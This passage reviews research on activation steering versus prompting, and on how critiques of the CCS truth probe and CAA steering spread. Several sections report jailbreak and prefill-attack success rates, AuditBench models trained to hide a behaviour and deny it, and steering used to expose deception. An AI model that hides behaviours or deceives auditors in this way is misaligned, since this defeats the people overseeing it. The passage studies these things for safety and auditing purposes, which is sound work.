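Panickssery and colleagues had checked for side effects with multiple-choice knowledge questions, on which CAA did little damage. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, used a more demanding test. MT-Bench consists of 80 conversations on subjects such as coding, mathematics and role-play, and GPT-4 scores the answers out of 10. The team steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards refusing harmful requests and measured both its safety and its MT-Bench score. They used ordinary jailbreak prompts and a stronger "prefill" attack, in which the attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer and has the model continue it. They also tried a system prompt that encouraged caution and LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning that trains a small set of added weights:

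| Intervention | Successful jailbreaks | Successful prefill attacks | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Steering, strength 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| Cautious system prompt | 11.6% | 90% | 3.54 |
| LoRA finetuning | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |

Stickland and colleagues wrote in a footnote that steering in some cases reduced performance about as much as halving pretraining compute would, and gave a loss of one MT-Bench point as an example. The footnote includes no calculation, so the comparison is only a rough guide. At a steering strength of 0.75, the loss was nearly two points.

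Prompting did even worse here. The model lost three points with the cautious system prompt, because it started refusing harmless requests, and two points with a second wording. Finetuning gave the best balance, protecting against prefill attacks nearly as well as strong steering and losing almost no quality.

The team reduced the cost of steering by preparing the model for it. In their method, KL-then-steer, they add random steering vectors while the model answers ordinary questions and train it to respond as the original model would without them. The training minimises

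$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(\text{LLM}_v(x)\,\|\,\text{LLM}(x)\right)\right]$$

where $\text{LLM}_v(x)$ is the steered model's probabilities for the next token, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far two sets of probabilities are apart. The vector still affects jailbreak prompts because they look unlike the training questions. At strength 0.75, the prepared model let through the same 74% of prefill attacks but scored 5.17 on MT-Bench instead of 4.67. Steering only those requests that a classifier flagged as unsafe also preserved quality. The researchers saw steering as a useful addition to finetuning, and not as a replacement for it.

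### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) was the largest early comparison of steering with simpler methods. It tested about a dozen methods on two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using 500 concepts for each of four combinations of model and layer. Most of the steering methods used 144 training examples per concept.

The concepts come from the labels of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without labelled data, to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept. An automatic process then labels each direction. The concepts include the Golden Gate Bridge and code with syntax errors.

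In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while the researchers steer it towards a concept. Another language model gives each answer a score of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept ($C$), how well it relates to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

If any of the three scores is zero, $S$ is also zero. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. A fluent answer that is full of bridges but ignores the instruction scores 2, 0 and 2, so it gets zero overall, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. For each concept, the researchers used five instructions to choose the best of 14 steering strengths and five others to measure the result. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept.

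They also tested how well each method detects a concept in text, measured by AUROC. These are the averages for the main methods:

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (finetuning of activations) | 0.741 | – |
| Full finetuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering vector) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
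| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Zou and colleagues' reading vector | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The difference of averages, the method behind CAA, scored about a quarter as high as prompting. Only ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, came close to the finetuning methods. It learns its vector by training on example answers instead of taking an average. The linear probe was nearly the best method for detecting concepts but nearly the worst for steering, which is strong evidence for Li and colleagues' point that a direction can identify a concept without influencing the output much.

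Wu and colleagues called the results sobering evidence of the limits of steering. Their version of the difference of averages differs from CAA, which pairs two answers to the same question. They subtracted the average for the model's normal answers to a shared set of other instructions, so less of the irrelevant content cancels out. Most of the concepts are also topics or features of the text. A prompt can tell the model to mention a bridge, but changing an attitude may be harder. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises AxBench because its concepts are narrow and not organised by subject or level of detail, and because its prompts were not designed to test them. It proposes a benchmark organised by level.

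Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the poor result for sparse autoencoders may be partly due to bad labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebutted the result in *Steering LLMs?*. They used a supervised procedure to choose and label the directions, and came close to the LoRA score. That is a large improvement, but LoRA was well below prompting in the original ranking.

### Methods that imitate prompting

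By 2026, researchers were using prompting as a model for better steering. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, recorded a model's activations for the same answer with and without a steering prompt and took the difference at every token. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, while CAA adds the same vector everywhere. They therefore trained a vector $z$ together with a small gate that sets the strength for each token:

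$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\,z$$

The weights $w$ and the offset $b$ are learned, and $\alpha$ is the overall strength. If $w \cdot h + b$ is 3 for one token and −1 for another, the first token receives $3\alpha z$ and the second receives nothing. The best version applies this at every layer and is trained to reproduce the changes the prompt makes.

On the AxBench concepts for layer 20, this method scored 0.871 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.120 on the larger one, against 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. HyperSteer, an earlier method in which a second network generates the vector from a written description, had already slightly outscored prompting, at 0.742 and 1.091. Heyman and Vandeputte also steered three models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. At the same level of coherence, all three models showed these traits more strongly with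 their method than with prompting, though on two of them the difference was about one point out of 100. Results on formatting instructions were less consistent. The larger Gemma model followed 71.9% of them with the method, 85.7% with prompting, and 93.1% with prompting and a single-layer version of the method combined.

This improves on a difference of averages, but the method learns from answers written in response to a steering prompt. It therefore needs examples in which prompting, or another model, has already produced the behaviour.

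Its lead on AxBench came from expressing the concept more strongly, but on the smaller model its answers also became noticeably less relevant, a drop that the overall score only partly reflects. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined such side effects in the broadest comparison so far. Their suite, SteerScope, applies 15 measures to 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. Besides fluency and relevance, the measures cover knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. For methods with adjustable strength, they plotted side effects against success across the range of strengths. No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without larger side effects.

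The next table gives some of their results for the smaller model, in English and averaged over four other languages. Each figure is a change from the unsteered model on a scale of 0 to 2, and PSR is the method of Heyman and Vandeputte:

| Method | Concept gain, English / other | Relevance lost, English / other | Fluency lost, English / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
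| LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| PSR, all layers | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

PSR expresses the concept more strongly than prompting but loses four times as much relevance in English. The difference of averages does worse than prompting on every measure. Its effect on the concept carries over fully to other languages, but the damage to relevance and fluency roughly doubles. Measuring only the intended effect would not reveal this damage.

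Yang and colleagues combined eleven kinds of side effect with equal weight, so someone who cared only about mathematics or only about safety might rank the methods differently. They describe the other recent test suites as narrower: SteeringSafety tests how steering affects other safety-related behaviour, FaithSteer-BENCH tests reliability under changing conditions, and CLaS-Bench tests 32 languages. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour affects others, across 67 behaviours and three models. Side effects were common and often asymmetric, so steering one behaviour could change a second even if steering the second didn't change the first. The team could largely predict these effects from the unsteered model's activations, which would let a developer check for likely problems before using a vector.

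Other recent methods compete with prompting outside AxBench. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steer only a few tokens, or just one, starting at the end of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the control of steering every token, with less damage to general abilities. The balance between control and general abilities was competitive with prompting, and better in some settings. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that its method beats prompting on truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models tested, but that prompting remains the strongest on AxBench.

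As of late 2026, prompting is still the better default for making a model write about a topic. The best trained steering methods can make a concept appear more strongly, though with trade-offs, and they match or beat prompting on some traits. The vectors that made steering popular in 2023 still perform much worse. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models. Prompting may be harder to beat on larger models, since its AxBench score was roughly 50% higher on the 9-billion-parameter model than on the 2-billion one.

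### Jobs that a prompt cannot easily do

Comparisons with prompting assume that the model will do what the prompt asks, but safety researchers are often interested in cases where it might not. A model that hides something can deny it when asked, and the user of a deployed model may write a harmful prompt.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested steering on models from AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark. Each model is finetuned to have a hidden behaviour and not to admit it, and an AI investigator tries to find out what the behaviour is. Herbster and colleagues gave the investigator a tool that steers the model towards honesty. On the models they tested, the investigator discovered about 80% to 90% of the hidden behaviours with this tool, compared with about 40% with an earlier honesty-steering tool.

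They had computed the vector from the original Llama 3.3 70B model, before anyone trained the hidden behaviours into it. In 50 invented scenarios, the model had made a specific mistake, such as overlooking a security flaw in some code, and the system prompt told it either to report the mistake or to deflect questions. A linear classifier trained on the two sets of activations provided the honesty direction. During generation, one of their methods checks each token's position $\rho$ along this direction and moves it only if it is below the classifier's boundary $m$:

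$$h' = h + (s - \rho)\,\hat{v} \;\text{ if } \rho < m, \qquad h' = h \;\text{ otherwise}$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the direction and $s$ is a position typical of honest answers. If the boundary is 0 and the target is 2, a token at −1.5 moves by 3.5 and a token at 1 does not move.

The same vector raised the model's score on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure to lie, from 53.6% to 81.2%. In the game Among Us, where some players win by deceiving the rest, steering the deceivers towards honesty raised the other side's win rate from 49% to 95%. Selective steering also did less damage to general abilities than adding a constant vector. But on Llama, many tokens in neutral text fell near or below the honesty boundary, so this method also changed ordinary answers and reduced their quality. A second method, which moves tokens in proportion to their distance from the boundary, preserved quality better.

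This is good evidence that steering can help an auditor, but it comes from a benchmark with planted behaviours, not an audit of a released model. The comparison was with an older steering tool, so it doesn't measure the advantage over the best possible questioning. A discovery rate also doesn't count false confessions, which an auditor would need to know about.

Some direct evidence suggests that steering can work better than a prompt on a safety-related trait. Stickland and colleagues tested sycophancy by checking whether a model picks a wrong answer because the user suggested it. Steering against sycophancy helped more than a system prompt telling the model to ignore the suggestion. Steering also lets a developer adjust its strength gradually, or apply different vectors to requests that the model is processing at the same time.

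### The baseline, the strength and the judge

How good a steering method looks depends heavily on what researchers compare it with. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports AxBench scores 75% to 151% above those of a difference of averages, but the method still scores below prompting on that benchmark. The wording of the prompt also matters. When Yang and colleagues replaced prompts that a language model had written for each concept with a fixed instruction, the concept gain on the smaller model fell from 0.96 to 0.77 and the loss of relevance rose from 0.11 to 0.30. LoRA loses as much relevance as the fixed instruction but has a much larger concept gain, so finetuning would have looked clearly better than prompting if the fixed instruction had been the baseline.

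Whether steering beats prompting can depend on how strongly the vector is applied, and so on how much loss of coherence researchers accept. On Qwen 2.5 7B, Heyman and Vandeputte found that a vector computed as an ordinary difference of averages scored 74.8 out of 100 for expressing the three personality traits when they accepted a coherence of 80, compared with 71.6 for prompting. When they required the steered answers to be as coherent as the prompted ones, the vector's score dropped to 34.8.

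Researchers can also inflate a result by choosing the steering strength on the same questions they use for the final score. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of steering against sycophancy, tunes the strength on one half of its questions and tests mostly on the other. It compares each vector with ten random ones of the same strength and flags settings at which the model seems to have broken down. Because activations are different sizes in Gemma and Qwen, a strength that is mild for one may be far too strong for the other, so the study tries strengths on Gemma that are ten times those it tries on Qwen.

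The judge is usually another language model, and it can mistake related words for the intended concept. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) compares how often four judge models detect a concept as steering gets stronger. To make the judgments more precise, its researchers rewrote the judge's instructions for the concept "evil" and added examples of related ideas that should not count. They doubted that finer-grained scores would help without careful instructions, because a judge might still give partial credit for loosely related words.

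## How quickly the negative findings spread

Corrections came quickly for both methods. Experiments that weakened the case for CCS appeared about three months after the original paper, and the full refutation appeared after twelve. The main critique of CAA took about seven months. It is harder to tell how many people noticed, because much of the discussion was in forum posts and at workshops.

### From CCS to its refutation

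Burns and colleagues posted CCS as a preprint, a paper made public before peer review, on 7 December 2022. They then published it at ICLR 2023, one of the main machine learning conferences. The table gives the critiques in order, with approximate lags counted from the preprint:

| Date | Critique | First appeared as | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2023 | *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* | forum post | 3 |
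| May 2023 | Emmons, on the role of the contrast pairs | forum post | 5–6 |
| June 2023 | Levinstein and Herrmann | preprint | 7 |
| 5 August 2023 | *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* | forum post | 8 |
| November 2023 | Fry and colleagues | workshop paper | 11 |
| 15 December 2023 | Farquhar and colleagues | preprint, with a forum post three days later | 12 |

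The forum posts appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked sites where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. None of the six critiques first appeared at a main conference, so someone who followed only those conferences in 2023 could have learned about CCS without seeing any of the objections to it.

Both readers and Burns himself had objections well before anyone ran new experiments. In a companion post about a week after the preprint, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (Burns, 2022), Burns warned that CCS might pick up what a human would say instead of the truth.

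Within weeks, a blogger posted a longer list of objections to CCS. The blogger argued that its 71% accuracy meant a 29% error rate, which was too high for a question like whether an AI system plans to kill everyone. The paper had compared CCS with asking the model plain questions, but not with prompts that tell the model to answer accurately. It had also scored the probes against correct answers, which may differ from what the model represents as true. Finally, a model that is good at role-play might contain hundreds of truth-like features, one for each worldview it can imitate.

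In the last objection, the blogger anticipated a later experiment. Normalisation is meant to stop a probe from just detecting the answer word. But suppose one number in the activations is 1 after "Yes" and −1 after "No", except that its sign is wrong 10% of the time. The average for the "Yes" versions is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Normalisation subtracts this average, leaving 0.2 for most of them and −1.8 for the rest. This doesn't change any signs, so a probe that uses the sign still identifies the answer word 90% of the time. A probe with a hidden layer could combine several such numbers and make fewer mistakes.

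When the blogger raised this by email, Burns replied that the method seemed in practice to work and not to find odd features of this kind. The blogger accepted the answer. The objection was good, but it had no effect until about half a year later, when Levinstein and Herrmann tested it by training probes with a hidden layer and found that the probes did little except detect the word "not".

Roger's experiments came 96 days after the preprint. Direct contact with the original team helped, and Roger thanked Burns and Ye in the post for answering many questions. Roger also warned that the released code contained major bugs and pointed readers to a corrected version.

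One correction to the paper took much longer to reach the preprint. Burns said that the conference version already labeled the first figure as showing training data, and promised that the preprint soon would too. But the preprint's only revision is dated 2 March 2024, almost a year after Roger's post, so the preprint kept the uncorrected figure until then.

Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind wrote that they had been keen to apply CCS and had spent a lot of time trying to turn it into a deception detector, which would compare a model's knowledge with its statements. So some of the twelve months went into trying to make the method work. Their acknowledgements name Burns, who introduced CCS, as well as Roger, Emmons, Belrose and Levinstein, so Burns and most of the method's main critics were in touch with one another by then. News of a problem could spread quickly within such a small group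 without reaching anyone outside it.

The team kept publicising the result in 2024. Varma discussed it in the interview with Filan, released on 25 April, and presented the work of Farquhar and colleagues in a talk that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published on 20 July.

### From CAA to its critiques

The CAA preprint by Panickssery and colleagues is dated 9 December 2023. The list of follow-ups below includes an overview of the problems with steering, *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024):

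| Date | Critique or comparison | Form | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2024 | Tan and colleagues | preprint and ICML workshop paper | 7 |
| October–November 2024 | Pres and colleagues; Brumley and colleagues | NeurIPS workshop papers | 10–11 |
| 23 November 2024 | Braun and colleagues, the "sober look" | blog and forum post | 11–12 |
| December 2024 | Tan and colleagues | NeurIPS main conference paper | 12 |
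| January 2025 | AxBench | preprint | 13 |
| May 2025 | Braun and colleagues, on seven types of prompt | preprint | 17 |

The workshop version of the July paper had a slightly different title, *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024). The work appeared at a main conference five months later, which gave the critique of CAA the same academic standing as CAA itself. The critiques of CCS did not gain comparable standing in their first year.

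In August 2024, shortly after Tan and colleagues posted their critique, the CAA paper by Panickssery and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, and a second award in the area of ethics, bias and fairness. The dates suggest that neither the CAA team nor the judges ignored the critique. The team last revised its preprint on 5 July, twelve days before the critique appeared, so it could not have responded in that version. The judges may well have made their decision before the critique came out.

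Dates can also make a correction look newer than it is. Tan and colleagues last revised their preprint on 4 May 2025, so some later papers cite it as a 2025 publication. Braun submitted the thesis on unreliable steering in June 2025, but the preprint is dated 19 February 2026.

### Early enthusiasm

The first reactions to CCS were unusually warm. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, responded to the paper by offering Burns a job, according to *A new AI lie detector can reveal its "inner thoughts"*, an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. Burns declined at first, then accepted after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appealed to him personally. Jacob Andreas, an MIT professor who had just published a paper on related questions, said "Wish I had this to cite". The job offer is only partly evidence of confidence in CCS, because it also reflects a judgement about Burns as a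 researcher.

Other researchers started building on the method almost at once, before Roger's experiments. The forum's list of pages that link to Burns's post includes a request for comments on ways to expand CCS, posted on 25 January 2023, and a theoretical framework for finding a model's concepts "by their shape", posted on 23 February.

Some readers were cautious from the start. One commenter under Burns's post liked the paper as a test of whether models represent truth simply, but doubted that it showed much about unsupervised methods. If truth has a simple linear representation, the commenter argued, supervised methods should find it easily too, so the important question was how simply models represent truth, not whether the method uses labels. The commenter also thought that a small improvement over zero-shot prompting was hard to interpret, because a model probably contains features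 very similar to what it is about to output.

By spring, a misunderstanding of how CCS works had spread. Roger wrote in March that people had often read a bit too much into the results. In May, Emmons reported that other researchers had repeatedly told him that CCS works by searching for logical consistency, and had rarely mentioned the contrast pairs. The original paper, released five months earlier, already included results that contradicted this explanation.

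CAA's launch was also enthusiastic. The forum post *Steering Llama-2 with contrastive activation additions* (Panickssery, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) appeared on 2 January. Its summary opened by claiming that adding a sycophancy vector was better at increasing or reducing sycophancy than supervised finetuning and few-shot prompting (giving the model worked examples). This was an odd result to lead with, because adding the vector had slightly lowered sycophancy in the larger model's multiple-choice answers. The claim fits the free-text results better, but someone who read only the summary would not have known that the evidence was mixed.

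### What forum readers voted for

LessWrong's editors chose the discussion post by Farquhar and colleagues as one of the few posts they "curate", or feature for a wider audience. The editor who chose it wrote that people had frequently described CCS as one of the biggest recent advances in aligning AI systems built with current methods. The editor also knew of dozens of people who had wanted to start research in this direction within the past year or two, and thought the post provided crucial evidence about whether they should. This is one person's impression, but an editor of the main forum for this kind of work was well placed to form one.

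The critiques received unequal attention. Readers can vote posts up or down, and the totals on later link lists were 164 points for Roger's post, 149 for the DeepMind discussion and 6 for the post on label imbalance. Despite its low score, the label imbalance post is arguably more important for safety work than Roger's finding about random probes. Its authors were newcomers, its topic was narrow and its title was technical, which may explain some of the gap.

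LessWrong also holds an annual vote on which posts have held up best. Of the 5,330 posts published there in 2022, 168 reached the final vote, and the site gives special treatment to the top 50. Burns's post came 50th in the *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, published on 2 February 2024, seven weeks after DeepMind's team had argued that the post's central method does not work.

Readers were voting on Burns's post, which mostly sets out an approach to research and states its own uncertainties, rather than on CCS itself. A reader could value the approach and still think the method failed, so the vote doesn't show that readers ignored the refutation. A post also needed at least one review to reach the final vote, and the one Burns's post received was fairly critical of the paper.

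### Lawrence Chan's review and its replies

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, posted the review on 15 January 2024. He thought it a pity that nobody had reviewed the post, given how much attention the work had received. He recalled that OpenAI's alignment team had been very excited about the paper, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent and usually pessimistic writer on AI risk, had called it "Very Dignified Work!". Chan had expected the method to fail and was pleasantly surprised when it did not.

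He gave Burns a lot of credit for running experiments on a problem that others thought intractable, and for bringing unsupervised knowledge discovery to a larger audience. But he thought the results were somewhat overstated, and that ordinary CCS no longer seemed a particularly promising way to elicit knowledge. He was fairly confident that the contrast pairs, not the consistency loss, were responsible for the accuracy. He also complained that the paper mentions the use of test labels to orient the probes in only one sentence, even though using them weakens its claim to be fully unsupervised.

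Chan preferred the forum post to the paper because it was more open about what could go wrong. He noted that the possibility of CCS finding a feature other than truth appears in the post but not in the paper. Forum readers therefore had the caveats from the first weeks, while people who read only the conference paper had to find them elsewhere.

The review is also evidence of how much work it takes to absorb a correction, and few readers of a paper would put in as much as Chan did. He spent about eight hours on the review, half of them refreshing his memory and rereading the paper. He cited several of the critiques but admitted he had not had time to work through DeepMind's two proofs, which were then a month old. In a footnote, he added that he had at first believed the paper dealt with the orientation of the probes in its experiments with few training examples. He noticed the mistake only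 after puzzling over the numbers for about five minutes.

One reply said that many people had dramatically overrated the empirical results because they misunderstood what the researchers had done, misunderstood why the method worked, and expected it to work in many cases where it doesn't. The writer thought the conceptual ideas in Burns's post were good, but had spread much further than they otherwise would have because of a misleadingly favourable impression of the experiments.

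Another reader suggested three reasons why CCS had gone viral:

- It came out when *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the report that introduced the problem, was still new and exciting.
- It looked like interpretability research, which studies how models work internally. This was arguably the leading approach to alignment at the time, and Anthropic and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, were both investing heavily in it.
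- It gave truth a clear mathematical definition, so it was an idea that people wanted to see succeed.

One reader objected to the second reason, saying that CCS works with a model's internals but doesn't help anyone understand them better than training an ordinary probe would. All three reasons are speculation after the fact, and nobody compared CCS with similar papers that failed to attract attention. The third seems the most plausible to methodologically cautious readers, since Emmons kept hearing the explanation about logical consistency rather than the one the paper's own results supported.

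By the end of the discussion, one participant accepted that people had overrated the paper, but no more than other viral work in the same community. Another agreed, but thought the misconceptions about CCS had lasted longer, probably because the conceptual ideas around it had held up.

At least one reader later described changing their mind. In a January 2025 comment on Emmons's post, they wrote that the CCS loss function once had "some mystique", and that most of their hope had come from writing the properties of truth into it. They said Emmons's post had reduced their excitement more than any other post had. They thought interest in the idea that neural networks represent human concepts in surprisingly simple ways had perhaps peaked in 2023, and that a lazy version of the idea had since gone out of favour. They did not think anyone had definitively refuted the idea itself.

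### The "sober look" at steering

Braun and colleagues published their retrospective on steering, the "sober look" post, on 23 November 2024, a little under a year after the CAA preprint. They collected the problems that had turned up over the preceding months. Many methods were unreliable outside the settings where their inventors had tested them, and some concepts could not be steered at all. Most tests used artificial formats such as multiple choice, and researchers usually evaluated new methods on their own datasets, so methods were hard to compare.

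They made four recommendations. Researchers should develop a theory of when steering works and when it is preferable to finetuning. They should work on shared benchmarks with realistic tasks, such as conversations with several turns, and look for examples where their methods fail. They should report how much steering damages a model's general abilities, for instance by running small versions of popular benchmarks or measuring how well the steered model still predicts high-quality text. They should also explore methods other than adding a fixed vector, because models may not represent every concept as a single direction.

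The post pointed out that vectors that work in one setting tend to work in others, so a developer can test a vector with little effort by trying it in a few contexts. It did not call for abandoning steering, which it suggested might be effective for specific purposes such as refusal.

The post is limited evidence that the critiques had spread, because Tan and Kirk, two of its authors, had also written the July critique, and it presents the workshop papers by Pres and colleagues and by Brumley and colleagues as the group's own work. It brought the findings to forum readers who might not have seen the papers, but it doesn't show that anyone outside the group had accepted them.

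Critics' claims could also lose their qualifications as they spread. Stickland and colleagues compared steering to a halving of pretraining compute in a footnote that gave no calculation. The "sober look" post repeated the comparison as a finding, so its readers could not tell that it was only a rough guide.

### Whether later work took note

Links between forum posts provide a small test of how far Roger's critique of Burns's post spread. The forum lists the posts and comments that link to each post. After 13 March 2023, 12 posts and comments linked to Burns's post, leaving out two automatic or statistical lists of posts and counting an essay published on two sites once. Only two of the 12 are also listed as linking to Roger's critique: a long essay against interpretability from August 2023 and a comment from that November.

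This sample is only illustrative. One of the other ten is the post on label imbalance, which is itself a critique, and some may have linked to Emmons or the DeepMind paper instead. Others may have mentioned CCS in passing, where discussing its flaws would have been out of place. Still, a reader who found CCS through one of these links would usually not have seen a link to Roger's experiments on the same page.

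Research papers that deal directly with the two methods have a better record. The following seven are illustrative too. All of them date from 2025 or 2026, and all set out to test, explain or replace CCS or steering with a fixed vector:

| Work | Method | How it treats the known problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues (2025) | CCS | Acknowledges that many prominent features are logically consistent |
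| Schouten and Bloem (2025) | CCS | Treats truth as one of several features that CCS can find |
| Canavan and colleagues (2026) | CCS | Tests it with features more prominent than truth |
| Braun and colleagues (2025) | CAA | Describes steering as sometimes unreliable or counterproductive |
| Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) | CAA | Looks for signs that predict when steering will work |
| Billa (2026) | fixed steering vectors | Predicts which concepts will respond |
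| *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) | fixed steering vectors | Argues that a poor choice of layer can make steering look unreliable |

None of the seven treats the original claims as settled. The clearest example is the abstract by Schouten and Bloem, which still says CCS has "shown promise" but presents it as a way to test whether a model represents two-valued features, "such as sentence truth". In 2022, the claim was that few features besides truth would satisfy the method's requirements, but by late 2025 the method was described as able to find other features too.

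Researchers who write such papers are also the most likely to know about the critiques, since anyone who sets out to repair a method will look up what is wrong with it. Braun and colleagues include an author of the "sober look", and Burns is a coauthor of the paper by Wen and colleagues. The sample gives little information about researchers who use a steering vector as a tool to study something else.

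The critique of CAA seems to have reached researchers outside its authors' circle. At ACL 2025, a year after the CAA paper won its award there, a team that tested several steering methods cited Tan and colleagues' finding that such methods can be brittle. The team also wrote that the literature had a "generalization blind spot", because most earlier studies reported results for only a few models.

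CAA remained influential. In March 2026, Paper Digest, a service that ranks research papers, listed the CAA paper by Panickssery and colleagues as the tenth most influential from ACL 2024. The paper could rank this high even if researchers widely accepted the critique, because studies that propose better steering methods or explain why CAA fails are likely to cite it.

### Failed replications in other fields

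Failed replications only weakly reduce a paper's citations in psychology and economics. *Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More Than Replicable Ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) used data from three large projects that had repeated published experiments from psychology, economics, and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate were cited more than papers that replicated, and the difference did not shrink after the failures became public. Only 12% of the citations made after a failure became public acknowledged it.

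In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (2022), von Hippel tracked citations to 98 psychology articles from 2008 for which other researchers published replication attempts in 2015. On average, a failed replication reduced an article's citations by 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited the replication attempt.

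Even after large collaborations of laboratories strongly contradicted four well-known psychological findings, favourable citations declined only slightly and unfavourable ones rose only slightly (Hardwicke and colleagues, 2021). Most articles that cited the original study did not mention the contradictory result. Among those that cited both and still favoured the original, about half explained why.

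Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2025) found a similar pattern in economics when they examined critical comments that the *American Economic Review* published between 2010 and 2020. Researchers rarely cited the comments and kept citing the criticised papers as before, even when a comment had identified a substantial problem.

Corrections to the two AI methods came very early by comparison. Replication results for the psychology articles in von Hippel's study appeared after seven years, while new experiments on CCS appeared after three months and its refutation after a year. Two of the twelve forum links, or about 17%, led to Roger's critique. That is close to the 12% that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found, but with so few links the similarity could easily be a coincidence.

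Another weakness of the comparison is that a failed replication suggests the original result was wrong, whereas the critics of CCS accepted its reported accuracy but disputed the explanation for it. Tan and colleagues also accepted that CAA often changes behaviour on average. A researcher can therefore cite Burns and colleagues for the idea of contrast pairs, or Panickssery and colleagues for the CAA method, without repeating anything the critics showed to be false. Omitting the critique is a mistake only when the later work depends on the disputed part.

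### What citations cannot show

Even counting citations to these papers is harder than it seems. The CAA paper's first author is listed as Nina Rimsky in the conference version and Nina Panickssery in the forum post, so researchers cite the same work under two names. The title of the critique by Tan and colleagues has two spellings, with "Analyzing" and "Generalization" at the workshop and "Analysing" and "Generalisation" at NeurIPS. A database that fails to merge such records will undercount citations to both papers. Citations to forum posts are even harder to count, because many researchers mention the posts only in a link or an acknowledgement, and half of the critiques of CCS in the first table were forum posts.

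Publication delays also make it harder to tell how quickly the findings spread. The CAA paper took eight months to get from preprint to conference. A paper that appeared in early 2025 and praised steering without reservations may have been largely finished before Tan and colleagues posted their results, so the omission of those results would not show that its authors had ignored them. Measuring how quickly a correction spread would require the date on which authors last changed their text, which often differs from the publication date.

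A citation is also weak evidence of what the person citing believes. Chan cited DeepMind's proofs as evidence against CCS while admitting he had not fully worked through them. Someone else might cite a critique because a reviewer asked for it, then use the criticized method as before.

A researcher who reads a critique and decides not to pursue the method will probably never cite either paper. The LessWrong editor knew of dozens of people who had wanted to work on CCS. If the DeepMind post persuaded half of them to drop the idea, citation counts would not show it.

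## What researchers worked on afterwards

Researchers seldom report dropping an idea, so the best evidence that a negative result changed their plans is their own account. Few have given one for truth probes or steering vectors. The two most detailed come from Google DeepMind, where one team tried to build a tool on CCS and another tried to improve the Gemini models with steering.

### DeepMind's planned deception detector

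The first team, Farquhar and colleagues, concluded from their work on a deception detector that CCS was not finding knowledge. On Chinchilla, their main model, k-means did roughly as well as CCS, often with higher average accuracy and always with less variation from run to run.

A poll of five of the paper's six authors gave a probability of more than 95% that CCS would not be directly helpful, and 70% that unsupervised consistency-based methods in general would not be. The difference is reasonable because the theorems and most of the experiments concern CCS, while the case against the wider class rests mainly on the argument that a model can simulate other agents' beliefs.

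The team had especially liked that CCS needs no labels. People who label examples of what a model knows can easily confuse what they know, what they think the model knows, and what it actually knows. After the project, the team returned to its earlier view that a full solution to eliciting latent knowledge is somewhere between "very very difficult" and "approximately impossible", while partial solutions are hard but possible. The team later edited the post to add that avoiding labels matters most in the worst case. Supervision is probably feasible in many ordinary cases, and the team called a supervised classifier like Azaria and Mitchell's a good place to start.

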